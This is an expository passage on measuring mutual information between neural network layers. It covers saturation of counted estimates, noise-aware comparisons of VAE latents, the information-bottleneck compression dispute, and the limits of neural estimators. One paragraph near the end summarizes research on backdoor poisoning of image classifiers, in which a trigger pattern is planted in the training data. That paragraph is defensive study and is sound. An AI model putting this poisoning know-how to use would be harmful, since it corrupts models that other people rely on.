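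Dividing by the smaller of the two entropies instead would give 1 for every pair in this table, as it did for *x* and its square, because one layer in each pair determines the other. A useful denominator has to increase with any information that only one of the two layers contains.

Even after normalizing, the layer in the same position may not score highest. If the second layer of the other network kept the first, fourth and fifth bits, it would share only 1 bit with the second layer of the first network, out of a joint entropy of 5. The ratio would be 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the other network's first layer. This result is reasonable as a comparison of content, since the two second layers keep mostly different bits, but it may disappoint someone who expects corresponding layers to match.

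The ratio does not solve the problem with invertible networks. If no layer merges any inputs, all the entropies in the formula are equal and the ratio is 1 for every pair. The ratio's usefulness therefore depends a good deal on how closely real networks resemble this case, even though few are invertible by design.

### When every example gets its own vector

With real data, the same thing happens for a simpler reason. Suppose we run *n* examples through two layers and every example gets a distinct activation vector in both. Each vector then occurs once, with a counted probability of 1/*n*, and so does each pair of vectors. All three entropies are log₂ *n*, so

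$$I(A;B)=\log_2 n+\log_2 n-\log_2 n=\log_2 n$$

For 10,000 images this is 13.3 bits, and for 60,000 it is 15.9 bits. The value is the same for corresponding layers, layers at opposite ends of two networks, an untrained layer and the pixels. The information ratio is 1 in every case.

The count is the same even when the true mutual information is zero. If the left and right halves of pure-noise images are independent, and one network receives only the left halves and the other only the right halves, their layers share no information. But if all 10,000 vectors in each layer are distinct, the count still gives 13.3 bits, because each left half occurred with exactly one right half in the sample.

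Gröger and colleagues calibrated other measures by shuffling the examples, but that doesn't help here. After a shuffle, each vector of one layer still occurs with exactly one vector of the other, so the score doesn't change.

This resembles Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about wide layers. Here, though, one unit is enough if its values are all different, because a lookup table with *n* rows can convert any column of distinct numbers into any other.

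The sprint avoided the sampling problem because its 32 sequences were the complete set of inputs. The input's true entropy was five bits, and the probabilities found by counting were exact for any grouping the tolerance produced. Coarser bins can also prevent saturation on larger datasets, but then the result depends on the choice of bins.

### Comparing noisy representations

The strongest case for mutual information comes from networks in which noise is part of the representation. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, worked mainly with variational autoencoders (VAEs). An autoencoder is trained to compress an image into a few numbers, called latent dimensions, and to rebuild the image from them. A VAE's encoder uses the image to set a mean and a spread for each latent dimension, then draws the number at random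 from that distribution.

If the distributions for two images overlap, a decoder can't always tell which image it received. The images are then partly distinct, whereas a deterministic layer either merges them or keeps them fully distinct. Mutual information therefore depends on how far apart the encoder places the images relative to the noise, and it need not reach its maximum for every pair of representations.

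Murphy and colleagues used two existing measures for comparing clusterings, which are ways of sorting data into groups. A deterministic layer defines a clustering by grouping together inputs that have the same activation vector. Normalized mutual information (NMI) divides the mutual information between two clusterings by the geometric mean of their entropies. Variation of information (VI) is the sum of their two conditional entropies, so it is zero for equivalent clusterings. The earlier pair of layers that keep one bit and five bits has an NMI of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and a VI of 4 bits.

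With noise, these formulas no longer give a perfect score to identical representations, because the entropy of a noisy representation includes the randomness of the noise. Murphy and colleagues' solution was to replace *H(U)* with *I(U;U′)*, where *U* and *U′* are two independent draws from the same encoder for the same input:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{I(U;U')\,I(V;V')}}$$

$$\mathrm{VI}(U,V)=I(U;U')+I(V;V')-2\,I(U;V)$$

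Without noise, *U′* is an exact copy of *U*, so *I(U;U′)* equals *H(U)* and the old formulas return.

For example, suppose the input is a fair bit and *U* is a copy of it with a 10% chance of error. Two such copies, made independently, match 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, so the old NMI between them is 0.32, even though both come from the same encoder. The new NMI is 1. Now let *V* be an error-free copy of the input. *U* and *V* share 0.53 bits, which gives a new NMI of 0.53/√0.32, or 0.94, and a VI of 0.26 bits. The small difference arises because *U* is a less reliable copy than *V*.

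The new VI is no longer a true distance, because the VI between two representations can be greater than the sum of their VIs to a third.

### Estimating the scores from overlaps

To calculate these scores, Murphy and colleagues used the fact that the noise in one representation is independent of the noise in the other. Given the input, *U* and *V* share nothing further, so

$$I(U;V)=I(X;U)+I(X;V)-I(X;U,V)$$

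Every term on the right involves the input, and the encoder explicitly gives the distribution of *U* for each input, so these terms are easier to estimate than the mutual information between two representations whose joint distribution is unknown.

They estimated the terms in two ways. The slower method draws many samples and compares how probable each one is for its own image with how probable it is on average over the dataset. The faster one calculates, for every pair of images in a sample of *N*, how much their distributions overlap:

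$$BC_{ij}=\int\sqrt{p(u\mid x_i)\,p(u\mid x_j)}\;du$$

This number, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never overlap. The table of coefficients gives a lower bound on the information:

$$I(X;U)\;\ge\;-\frac1N\sum_i\log_2\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_j BC_{ij}\Bigr)$$

The bound assumes that the sampled images represent the dataset well. Suppose two images have Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation. If their means are one standard deviation apart, the coefficient is 0.88 and the bound is 0.09 bits. If they are four standard deviations apart, the coefficient is 0.14 and the bound is 0.82 bits, close to the 1 bit needed to tell two images apart with certainty. The table for two representations taken together is the entry-by-entry product of their individual tables, so once those exist, a comparison needs nothing else.

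If no distributions overlap, the table has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the bound is log₂ *N*. With the 1,000 images that Murphy and colleagues usually sampled, the bound can't exceed about 10 bits. Counted mutual information has the same maximum, but here a representation reaches it only if it separates the images well relative to its noise.

### What the noisy scores found

Murphy and colleagues first tried the measures on 64 data points placed in nine artificial spaces of one or two dimensions. As a check, they trained a classifier on each space to identify the data point from a noisy sample, then compared the classifiers' average predictions. VI ranked the pairs of spaces much as this comparison did, without classifiers.

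Three of the spaces arranged the points along differently shaped curves. NMI and VI detected their similarity, but linear CKA missed it, as did an earlier measure for noisy representations that aligns spaces by prescribed transformations such as rotations. NMI and VI also recognized two spaces that each split the data into two groups in different ways, as did a version of CKA that used the overlap coefficients as its kernel. That version agreed closely with NMI overall, so much of the benefit seems to come from taking the noise into account, which a similarity index can do without information theory.

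They then looked for latent dimensions that recur when training starts from different random weights. For each setting, they trained 50 models with ten latent dimensions each and compared the dimensions pairwise by NMI, leaving out any that carried less than 0.01 bits. On a dataset of simple shapes, models with a weak penalty on the information they transmitted had little in common beyond a dimension for the size of the shape. With a penalty four times as strong, dimensions for horizontal position, vertical position and size repeatedly appeared.

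For pictures of cars, seven kinds of dimension recurred across the models, but they did not match the factors that the dataset's makers had varied. Three of them mixed the camera's position with properties of the car in the same way across models. A comparison with the known factors would have missed this consistency. Models trained by two other methods produced recognizably similar dimensions.

Murphy and colleagues also showed why raw mutual information needs normalizing. They trained several VAEs on hue, which is circular, but gave each only one latent dimension. A line can't represent a circle without a break, so every model gave some similar hues very different representations. Murphy and colleagues then searched for a two-dimensional representation that was as similar as possible, on average, to all of these. When they measured similarity with NMI or VI, the result came closer to a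 circle as they added models. Raw mutual information instead produced scattered points that did not overlap at all. It does not penalize a representation for containing information that the others lack, so nothing in the search favoured overlap between neighbouring hues.

### How much of the objection remains

Normalization and noise together address much of Kornblith and colleagues' objection, but only when the noise makes some examples hard to tell apart. Murphy and colleagues compared the full ten-dimensional latent spaces of five models per setting, using the slower estimator because the fast one would have saturated. For the car pictures, most models kept almost all of the nearly 18,000 images well separated, so they carried the full entropy of the dataset, about 14 bits. Murphy and colleagues call the information content of these models "trivially similar".

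On a dataset of photographed toys, no model carried more than about 80% of the available information, and the comparison became informative again. For one training method, changing a setting altered how similar the five models were to one another but hardly affected how much information each carried.

The consistency of the models dropped at about the point in training where the amount of information rose sharply, and afterwards all five models came to hold nearly the same information. NMI was unreliable when a space carried very little information, because its denominator was close to zero, so VI was usually the better measure for whole spaces.

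Ordinary image classifiers and language models have no such noise when they process an input, so applying these measures to their layers requires adding some. The result then depends on the size of the noise relative to the activations. For the five-value unit *x*, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves almost all of the 2.32 bits, and a standard deviation of 10 removes nearly all of them. The sprint's tolerance had a similar effect, because it also set a scale below which differences were ignored.

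In one case, Murphy and colleagues derived the noise from the model itself. The model was InfoGAN-CR, a type of image generator whose encoder does not supply a distribution for each image. They encoded an image, generated 256 new images with the same latent values but everything else random, and encoded those. The mean and spread of the new codes defined a Gaussian distribution for the original image, so the noise reflects which differences the model treats as irrelevant to the code. This procedure requires a generator, which a classifier doesn't come with. Murphy and colleagues also worked mostly with spaces of ten dimensions or fewer, and they warn that reliable estimates may be hard to get in larger ones.

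## The dispute over whether training compresses information about the input

Besides comparing two layers, researchers can use mutual information to compare a layer with the network's input and with the correct answers. The best-known attempt to do this, in 2017, led to the claim that networks spend most of their training discarding information about their inputs, and that this is largely why they don't overfit. Much of the dispute that followed was about what the experiments had measured.

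### The information plane

Let *X* be the input, *Y* the correct label and *T* the activations of a layer. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed plotting each layer as a point on the information plane. The horizontal coordinate is *I(X;T)*, the information the layer keeps about the input, and the vertical coordinate is *I(T;Y)*, the information it gives about the label.

Suppose the input is 12 random bits and the label is the first of them. A layer that copies the input has 12 bits of mutual information with the input and 1 bit with the label, written (12, 1). A layer that keeps only the first bit has (1, 1), and one that keeps only the second bit has (1, 0). The data processing inequality implies that neither coordinate can increase from one layer to the next.

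The plane grew out of the information bottleneck, a method from 1999 for finding short summaries of data that still predict something of interest. It looks for the representation that minimizes

$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y)$$

The constant β sets how heavily each bit about the label counts relative to each bit about the input. With β = 2, the full copy scores 12 − 2 = 10, a layer that gives the same output for every input scores 0, and the layer that keeps only the first bit scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is the lowest and therefore best score of the three.

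### Two phases in a small network

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked layers across the information plane during training. Their inputs were the 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits, with each digit standing for a point on a sphere. The label was a yes-or-no property that did not change when the sphere was rotated, and the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about it. The network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Its hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens as it approaches −1 and 1.

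Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins so that they could estimate probabilities by counting. They treated two inputs as having the same activations if every unit's activation fell into the same bin for both. They did this for 50 networks that differed in their starting weights and training examples.

When Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers moved through the plane in two stages. During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), information about the label rose quickly. They linked this rise to the falling training error, and later authors call this stage the fitting phase. In the compression phase, which lasted for most of the remaining 10,000 or so epochs, information about the input slowly fell while information about the label mostly kept rising. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression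 phase also removed information about the label, which they compared to overfitting.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch of examples. Until about epoch 350, the average update was much larger than the variation between batches. After that, the variation was larger, and the weights moved almost at random among settings with low error. They argued that this random movement maximizes the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer is known, and so lowers *I(X;T)*.

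Proponents of this explanation believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. They also used it to explain why depth helps. If the time needed to compress by random wandering grows exponentially with the amount of compression, several layers that each do part of the compression will finish much sooner than one layer that does it all.

### One neuron with a growing weight

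Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that none of the theory's three main claims holds in general: that training has two phases, that compression causes good performance on new examples, and that random wandering causes compression.

In their main experiment, Saxe and colleagues repeated the original one with a different activation function. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so it has no upper limit. With ReLU in the hidden layers, the compression phase disappeared. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes one exception, the last layer, which still used saturating units. Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness between batches, and still reproduced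 the original findings, so random wandering can't be the cause of the compression.

A model with one hidden neuron shows how compression can appear without any learning. The input *x* is Gaussian with variance 1, the neuron outputs tanh(*wx*), and the observer sorts this output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Since *x* determines the bin, the measured information is simply the entropy of the bins:

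$$I(X;\mathrm{bin}(T))=H(\mathrm{bin}(T))$$

The output lands in one of the two end bins when it is above 14/15 or below −14/15, which happens when |*wx*| exceeds 1.68. A larger weight therefore puts more outputs in the end bins. The table shows the results for four weights. It also includes a ReLU neuron for comparison, with bins of the same width continued upwards as far as necessary.

| Weight *w* | Tanh outputs in the end bins | Tanh, binned information (bits) | ReLU, binned information (bits) |
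|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 | 6.8 |

When the weight is small, the tanh outputs are close to zero and fall into only a few bins. At a weight of 1, they spread almost evenly across the bins, and the information nears its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. At larger weights, the outputs gather at the two ends of the range, and the information falls towards 1 bit. For the ReLU neuron, half of the inputs always give zero, but the outputs for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows.

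The values in the tanh column rise and then fall, as *I(X;T)* would in a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. A growing weight is enough to produce this pattern, even though the model has no labels to fit. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that the weights in their layers grew significantly during training.

Saxe and colleagues did find that when only part of the input mattered for the task, hidden layers compressed information about the irrelevant part, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. This compression happened during fitting rather than in a later phase.

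### Why the exact value does not change

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that the exact value of *I(X;T)* can't show a compression phase in a deterministic tanh network. The reason depends on whether the inputs are continuous.

For continuous inputs, the information is usually infinite. Putting activations into bins is a form of processing, so it can't add information:

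$$I(X;T)\;\ge\;I(X;\mathrm{bin}(T))=H(\mathrm{bin}(T))$$

If a unit's activations have a smooth distribution, halving the width of sufficiently narrow bins adds about one bit to the entropy on the right-hand side, and the bins can be halved indefinitely. In the one-neuron model with a weight of 1, 30 bins give 4.9 bits and 30,000 bins give about 14.8. The exact mutual information is at least as large as every binned value, so it is infinite. The same is true at a weight of 100, where the binned value had fallen almost to 1 bit.

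If every example in a finite dataset has its own activation vector, the information is constant at log₂ *n*, the value given in the previous section. For the 4,096 patterns, this is exactly 12 bits.

In a tanh network the vectors are almost always distinct. For a unit to give the same output for inputs *a* and *b*, its weights *w* must satisfy

$$w\cdot(a-b)=0$$

because tanh is strictly increasing and never maps two numbers to one. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this equation with probability zero. The same reasoning carries over to later layers, including narrow ones. ReLU units can merge inputs because they map all negative numbers to zero, so the constant value is not guaranteed for them.

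The fall in information about the input that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed depended on the size of the bins. Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the information curves for the same network and found that they flattened out at the full 12 bits as the bins became smaller. Coarse bins can limit the measured information whatever the network has learned. For example, a layer with two units and 30 bins per unit has only 900 possible combinations, so its binned information can't exceed about 9.8 bits.

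An artificial layer makes the difference between the exact and the measured value easy to see. Number the 4,096 patterns *x* = 0 to 4,095, let the label be 0 or 1 equally often, and let a single unit output

$$T=\text{label}+0.000001\,x$$

The second term is never larger than about 0.004. Anyone who can read the output exactly can round it down to get the label, then subtract the label and multiply by a million to get *x*, so the unit carries all 12 bits. But a reader whose measurements have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 learns the label and almost nothing else, just over 1 bit in total. A reader who uses bins of width 1/15 learns exactly 1 bit.

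If training had started from a coefficient of 0.0001 instead, the outputs for each label would initially have spanned about 0.4, or seven bins. With the patterns spread evenly between the labels, the binned information would have fallen from about 3.7 bits to 1 bit during training. The exact value would have stayed at 12 bits, so the network would have kept all its information about *x* while making *x* much harder to read from the output.

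### Adding noise to the network

Goldfeld and colleagues solved this by adding independent Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, both during and after training. The next layer receives only the noisy version, so the network itself loses very fine differences between activations, and *I(X;T)* becomes finite and changes with the weights.

A small amount of noise need not harm the network much. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a convolutional network made about 50 errors without noise, 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, and 51 at 0.1, but 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. At low noise levels, the noisy networks also learned representations similar to those of the noiseless one.

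Goldfeld and colleagues illustrated compression with a single noisy tanh neuron. They trained it on four inputs, giving −3, −1 and 1 one label and 3 the other. When the weight is small, the four outputs are close together and the noise hides their differences. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and if the noise no longer hides any of the differences, the neuron carries 2 bits of information about the input. As the weight grows further, the three outputs that share a label reach the flat end of tanh one after another and merge there. The neuron then distinguishes only the group of three inputs from the fourth input, and carries 0.81 bits.

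One can split the information into a part about the label, *C*, and a part about which input within the label's group occurred:

$$I(X;T)=I(C;T)+I(X;T\mid C)$$

When all four outputs are distinguishable, the two terms are 0.81 and 1.19 bits. After the merger, the first term is still 0.81 bits and the second is zero, so compression has removed only differences between inputs with the same label.

Goldfeld and colleagues found the same process in a noisy version of the original seven-layer network. In a layer of three units, the layer's information about the input rose during roughly the first 28 epochs. It began to fall around epoch 80, when the activations started to form clusters of inputs that mostly shared a label. Saturating units then pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations, and the information fell further. Compression can therefore be real in a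 noisy network, and it mainly reflects a narrower spread of activations within clusters.

"Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks" (Goldfeld et al., 2019) concluded that the earlier experiments on deterministic networks had detected clustering of the activations. Those experiments sorted activations into bins and used the entropy of the binned activations to estimate mutual information. As clusters tighten, the activations occupy fewer bins and the entropy falls. The binned value is a poor estimate of mutual information but a reasonable measure of clustering at the scale of the bins.

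The noise level matters in the same way as the bin width. When Goldfeld and colleagues used much more noise, the units still saturated and the activations still clustered, but the information barely fell. The noise had blurred the members of each cluster together from the start of training, so moving them closer together made little difference.

The results of Goldfeld and colleagues also weaken both of the simpler explanations of compression. Saturation isn't necessary, because a network with purely linear units also lost information as it projected its activations into fewer dimensions and formed clusters. Compression also seemed unnecessary for good performance. When they trained the tanh network with a penalty that kept the weight vectors of its units close to perpendicular and of length 1, most units didn't saturate and compression almost disappeared, but test accuracy was 98%, compared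 with 97% without the penalty. In the network without the penalty, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 while two layers were still compressing. This evidence comes from one small task, and Goldfeld and colleagues say only that compression and generalization may not be causally related.

With ReLU units, the noisy network showed almost no compression, as Saxe and colleagues had found without noise. Many activations gathered at zero, which lowered the information, but others kept moving out along the positive axes, which raised it by about as much.

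Binned entropy can also miss clustering in larger networks, because wide layers have so many bins. In the digit classifier trained without added noise, Goldfeld and colleagues gave each unit just two bins, for positive and negative values. The entropy still stayed close to its maximum of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, in every layer throughout training, because almost every image had its own combination of signs. But the distances between images showed clear clustering. In the two fully connected layers, images of the same digit were closer together than images of different digits after a single epoch.

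### Replies and later measurements

*Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports that, in the public review of Saxe and colleagues' paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected the critics' way of estimating mutual information. It also gives its own estimates, which show both phases. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprints the original paper with its claim of two phases unchanged.

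Part of this problem already appears in the original paper, which states that for deterministic functions, mutual information can't distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one, and presents noise as the solution. This noise turns a yes-or-no label into a probability that depends on how far the input is from the decision boundary. That makes the label uncertain, but it doesn't add noise to the hidden layers, where Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured compression by binning.

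A stronger reply is that better measurement might show compression in ReLU networks too. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used estimators that adjust to the activations instead of fixed bins. It found compression with three activation functions that don't saturate at both ends: ELU, Swish and a centered version of softplus. Tanh networks still compressed most. ReLU networks varied from run to run, and compression sometimes came before fitting. Their average over 50 starting points showed no distinct phases. These results count against the view that only saturation produces compression, but they don't support a regular sequence of fitting followed by compression.

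Changing the architecture could remove compression even where Saxe and colleagues' account predicts it. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in the convolutional or fully connected layers of standard convolutional networks, whether they used tanh or other activation functions.

Another way to settle the dispute is to study networks in which the exact mutual information is informative. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) did this with quantized networks, whose units can take only a limited number of values. The bins are then part of the network's own computation, so counting gives the mutual information exactly. All layers showed a fitting phase and the output layer always compressed, but whether the hidden layers compressed depended on the activation function. The original observation of compression was therefore not merely an artefact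 of binning, and the objection that some networks don't compress was also right.

This result is relevant to ordinary networks because computers store numbers with finite precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 for any input above about 9. In the one-neuron model with a weight of 100, this makes more than 90% of the outputs exactly −1 or 1. The proof that tanh never merges inputs applies to real numbers, but a strongly saturated unit in a computer does merge them. At a weight of 1, rounding merges very few inputs, while sorting the outputs into 30 bins already discards nearly everything beyond the first five bits.

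Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed the evidence for the theory and found it mixed. He concluded that compression in the information plane is often a geometric tightening of the activations and not necessarily a loss of information. He saw this as a new justification for using the plane, as a picture of geometry. It also makes two information planes hard to compare unless they were computed with the same estimator at the same scale.

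Some defenders have changed the theory instead. *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) concedes that ReLU networks may show only a fitting phase and adds an auxiliary function to cover these cases. The extended theory is compatible with both compression and its absence, so observing either no longer tests it.

Researchers now often accept the criticism and add noise from the start. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, studied image classifiers whose training data an attacker had altered. The attacker puts a small pattern on some images and labels them all as one class, so the trained network assigns any image with the pattern to that class. In a noisy version of ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, information about the input rose early in training and later fell. It stayed higher for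 the altered images than for clean ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network encodes both the pattern and the original content of the altered images.

They showed that the rise and fall can occur in networks much larger than the original one. But they tuned the amount of noise as a training setting and estimated the information with a second trained network, so the size of the fall depends on both the noise and the estimator. Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, still treats the two-phase claim as controversial. He assumes throughout that all variables have been made discrete, partly because mutual information between continuous variables can be infinite.

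### Dividing a ReLU network into regions

ReLU networks can also be described discretely without bins or noise. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and inputs with the same combination of on and off units form a region. Within a region, the network computes one linear function plus a constant. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses these regions to measure information about the label. This is the quantity on the vertical axis of the information plane, so the paper does not address whether training removes information about the input.

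Let Π be the region of an input, as determined by all units up to and including the layer *T*. Region and activations together carry *I(Y;Π,T)* about the label, and one can count this information in two orders:

$$I(Y;\Pi)+I(Y;T\mid\Pi)=I(Y;T)+I(Y;\Pi\mid T)$$

Rearranging gives the decomposition

$$I(Y;T)=\underbrace{I(Y;\Pi)}_{\text{routing}}+\underbrace{I(Y;T\mid\Pi)}_{\text{within regions}}-\underbrace{I(Y;\Pi\mid T)}_{\text{routing loss}}$$

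The routing term measures how well the region alone predicts the label. The second term measures how much the exact activations improve that prediction when the region is already known. The routing loss measures how much knowing the region would improve a prediction made from the activations alone. It is positive when inputs from different regions have the same activations but tend to have different labels.

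A small network shows how the terms can cancel. Its input *x* is Gaussian with mean zero. The first layer has two units, max(*x*, 0) and max(−*x*, 0), and the second layer has one unit that adds them, so *T* = |*x*|. The two regions are positive and negative *x*. The table gives the terms in bits for two possible labels.

| Label | Routing | Within regions | Routing loss | *I(Y;T)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
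| Whether *x* is positive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether \|*x*\| is above its median | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the region identifies the label, but the second layer folds the two regions onto each other, so its activations carry no information about the label. In the second row, the activations identify the label and the region carries no information about it. Routing information can therefore be higher or lower than the information in the layer itself.

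Routing information can never fall from one layer to the next, because each layer's pattern includes the patterns of all earlier layers and the regions only become finer. Its definition therefore guarantees the rise with depth that the 2026 analysis observed on all three of its datasets. The data processing inequality implies the opposite for *I(Y;T)*, which can never rise from one layer to the next.

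One can estimate the routing term by running a set of examples through the network and counting how often each label occurs in each region. Across 75 small networks, these estimates correlated at 0.91 with estimates from fixed bins and at 0.92 with estimates from automatically grouped activations. The count is therefore consistent with other ways of making activations discrete, but the correlations don't show that any of these estimates is close to *I(Y;T)*.

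The count is reliable only if most regions contain several examples. The analysis measures this by occupancy, the number of occupied regions divided by the number of examples. For 10,000 images of handwritten digits, reduced to ten numbers each, the occupancy at the last of three hidden layers was 0.12 with 7 units per layer, 0.74 with 15 and 0.998 with 50. In the widest network, nearly every image was the only one in its region, as in Goldfeld and colleagues' test with two bins per unit. The region then identifies the image and therefore its label, so the estimate equals the entropy of the labels, about 3.32 bits, whatever the network has learned.

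Merging regions in which the network computes nearly the same linear function can help. For inputs of ten or more dimensions, merging brought the estimate for the 15-unit networks 0.27 to 0.43 bits below this ceiling. In the 50-unit networks, nearly every region had its own function, and the estimate stayed within 0.004 bits of the ceiling. Merging also requires choosing a tolerance, which makes the method less independent of arbitrary settings in the cases where merging is needed.

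Even below the ceiling, high routing information doesn't prove that a network has learned the classes. As a control, the analysis used networks trained on randomly permuted labels for points in the plane from seven classes. The true labels have an entropy of 2.64 bits. A network with three layers of 25 units classified only 15.9% of test points correctly, but its regions still carried 2.43 bits about the true labels, or 2.33 after merging. Points of the same class lie close together in this dataset, so any sufficiently fine division of the plane will mostly separate the classes.

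## How well mutual information can be estimated from activations

Adding noise to a network makes the mutual information between its layers finite, but researchers must still estimate it from a finite sample of activations. Binning makes the result depend on the bin width, so most recent work uses estimators without fixed bins. One common kind counts neighbouring examples, and another trains a small network to tell real pairs of activations from shuffled ones.

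### Counting neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues introduced the best-known neighbour-counting method, usually called KSG after their initials. Suppose we have *N* examples, each with activations in layers *A* and *B*. The distance between two examples is their distance in *A* or in *B*, whichever is larger. For each example *i*, we find the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. We then count how many examples are closer than this in *A* alone, *n_A*, and in *B* alone, *n_B*. The estimate is

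$$\hat I(A;B)=\psi(k)+\psi(N)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\psi(n_A(i)+1)+\psi(n_B(i)+1)\bigr]$$

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and dividing the result by ln 2 converts it to bits. If the layers are closely related, examples that are close in *A* are also close in *B*, so both counts stay near *k*. The counts are much higher if the layers are unrelated, because most of an example's neighbours in *A* are far away in *B*. With 10,000 examples and *k* = 3, counts of 158 in both layers give an estimate of zero, and counts of 30 give about 4.8 bits.

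The method assumes that examples are spread evenly within the small box around each one. This is never quite true, but using the same distance in *A*, in *B* and in both together cancels much of the resulting error. Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimates averaged zero in all their tests on independent variables, but they could not prove that this always holds.

The assumption fails when two variables depend on each other very strongly. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) illustrates this with points along a narrow diagonal, which leave most of each box empty. The formula also has a maximum, which is about 12 bits with 10,000 examples and *k* = 3. It gives this value for a continuous unit and an exact copy of it, although their true mutual information is infinite.

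Repeated values are another problem, because the method assumes that no two examples are at exactly the same distance. Kraskov and colleagues break ties by adding noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to the data. ReLU activations need similar care because many are exactly zero.

### Training a critic

Variational estimators train a network, the critic, to give a high score *T(a,b)* to activation vectors that come from the same example and a low score to vectors from different examples. One such estimator, MINE (2018), uses the bound

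$$I(A;B)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\text{real}}[T]-\ln\mathbb E_{\text{shuffled}}\!\left[e^{T}\right]$$

The bound is exact if the critic's score is the logarithm of *p(a,b)/(p(a)p(b))*. The first term is then the mutual information by definition, and the second is ln 1 = 0. A worse critic gives a lower value, so the critic is trained to maximize the bound.

InfoNCE, also from 2018, uses a batch of *K* examples and asks the critic to pick out each vector's real partner from all *K* candidates:

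$$I(A;B)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\!\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log_2\frac{e^{T(a_i,b_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j}e^{T(a_i,b_j)}}\right]$$

The fraction is *K* times the probability that the critic assigns to the real partner. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the fraction can't exceed *K*, and the estimate can't exceed log₂ *K*. For a batch of 1,024, a critic that always assigns the real partner a probability of 1 gives 10 bits, one that always assigns it one half gives 9, and one that assigns every candidate the same probability gives 0. Measuring 20 bits would take a batch of more than a million examples, and the critic would have to score about a trillion pairs.

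### Why no guarantee can exceed the order of ln *N*

MINE's formula has no such maximum, but its second term depends on an average of exponentials, which a few very rare pairs can dominate. Suppose the critic scores every real pair in the sample 50 and every shuffled pair 0. The estimate is then 50 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or about 72 bits. Suppose also that one in *N* of all possible shuffled pairs would score 50. A sample of *N* shuffled pairs has at least a one-in-four chance of including none of these. But they raise the true average of the exponentials to at least *e*⁵⁰/*N*, which reduces the bound to at most ln *N*.

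McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that this difficulty is not specific to MINE. They considered any method that reports a lower bound and is correct with high probability whatever the distribution. Let *p* be the distribution of real pairs and *q* that of shuffled pairs. The mutual information is the average of ln(*p*/*q*) over real pairs. Suppose the method even knows *p* exactly and has to learn about *q* from *N* samples. We replace *q* with a mixture:

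$$\tilde q=\left(1-\frac1N\right)q+\frac1N\,p$$

The mixture is never smaller than *p*/*N*, so the average of ln(*p*/*q̃*) is at most ln *N*. A sample of *N* pairs from the mixture has at least a one in four chance of containing none that came from *p*, in which case it looks just like a sample from *q*. A method that is reliable for the mixture must therefore also give an estimate of at most ln *N* for most samples from *q*, however large the true value is.

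Knowing *p* exactly is an artificial assumption, so McAllester and Stratos also proved a version for methods that have only samples of real pairs. If such a lower bound is correct at least 99% of the time, then with *N* ≥ 50 samples, it stays below

$$2\ln N+5$$

nats at least 96% of the time. The proof uses the birthday problem. If 10,000 activation vectors are all different, the layer may have infinitely many possible vectors, or it may have only a few hundred million, because a sample of this size would probably contain no repeats in either case. The sample therefore can't guarantee an entropy much above the logarithm of *N*², and mutual information cannot exceed entropy.

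In bits, this limit is about 34 for 10,000 examples and 47 for a million. Guaranteeing that the mutual information is at least 100 bits would require at least 90 trillion examples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the required sample size as growing exponentially with the mutual information. The original paper on MINE had claimed that far fewer examples would be enough, but McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to an error in its proof.

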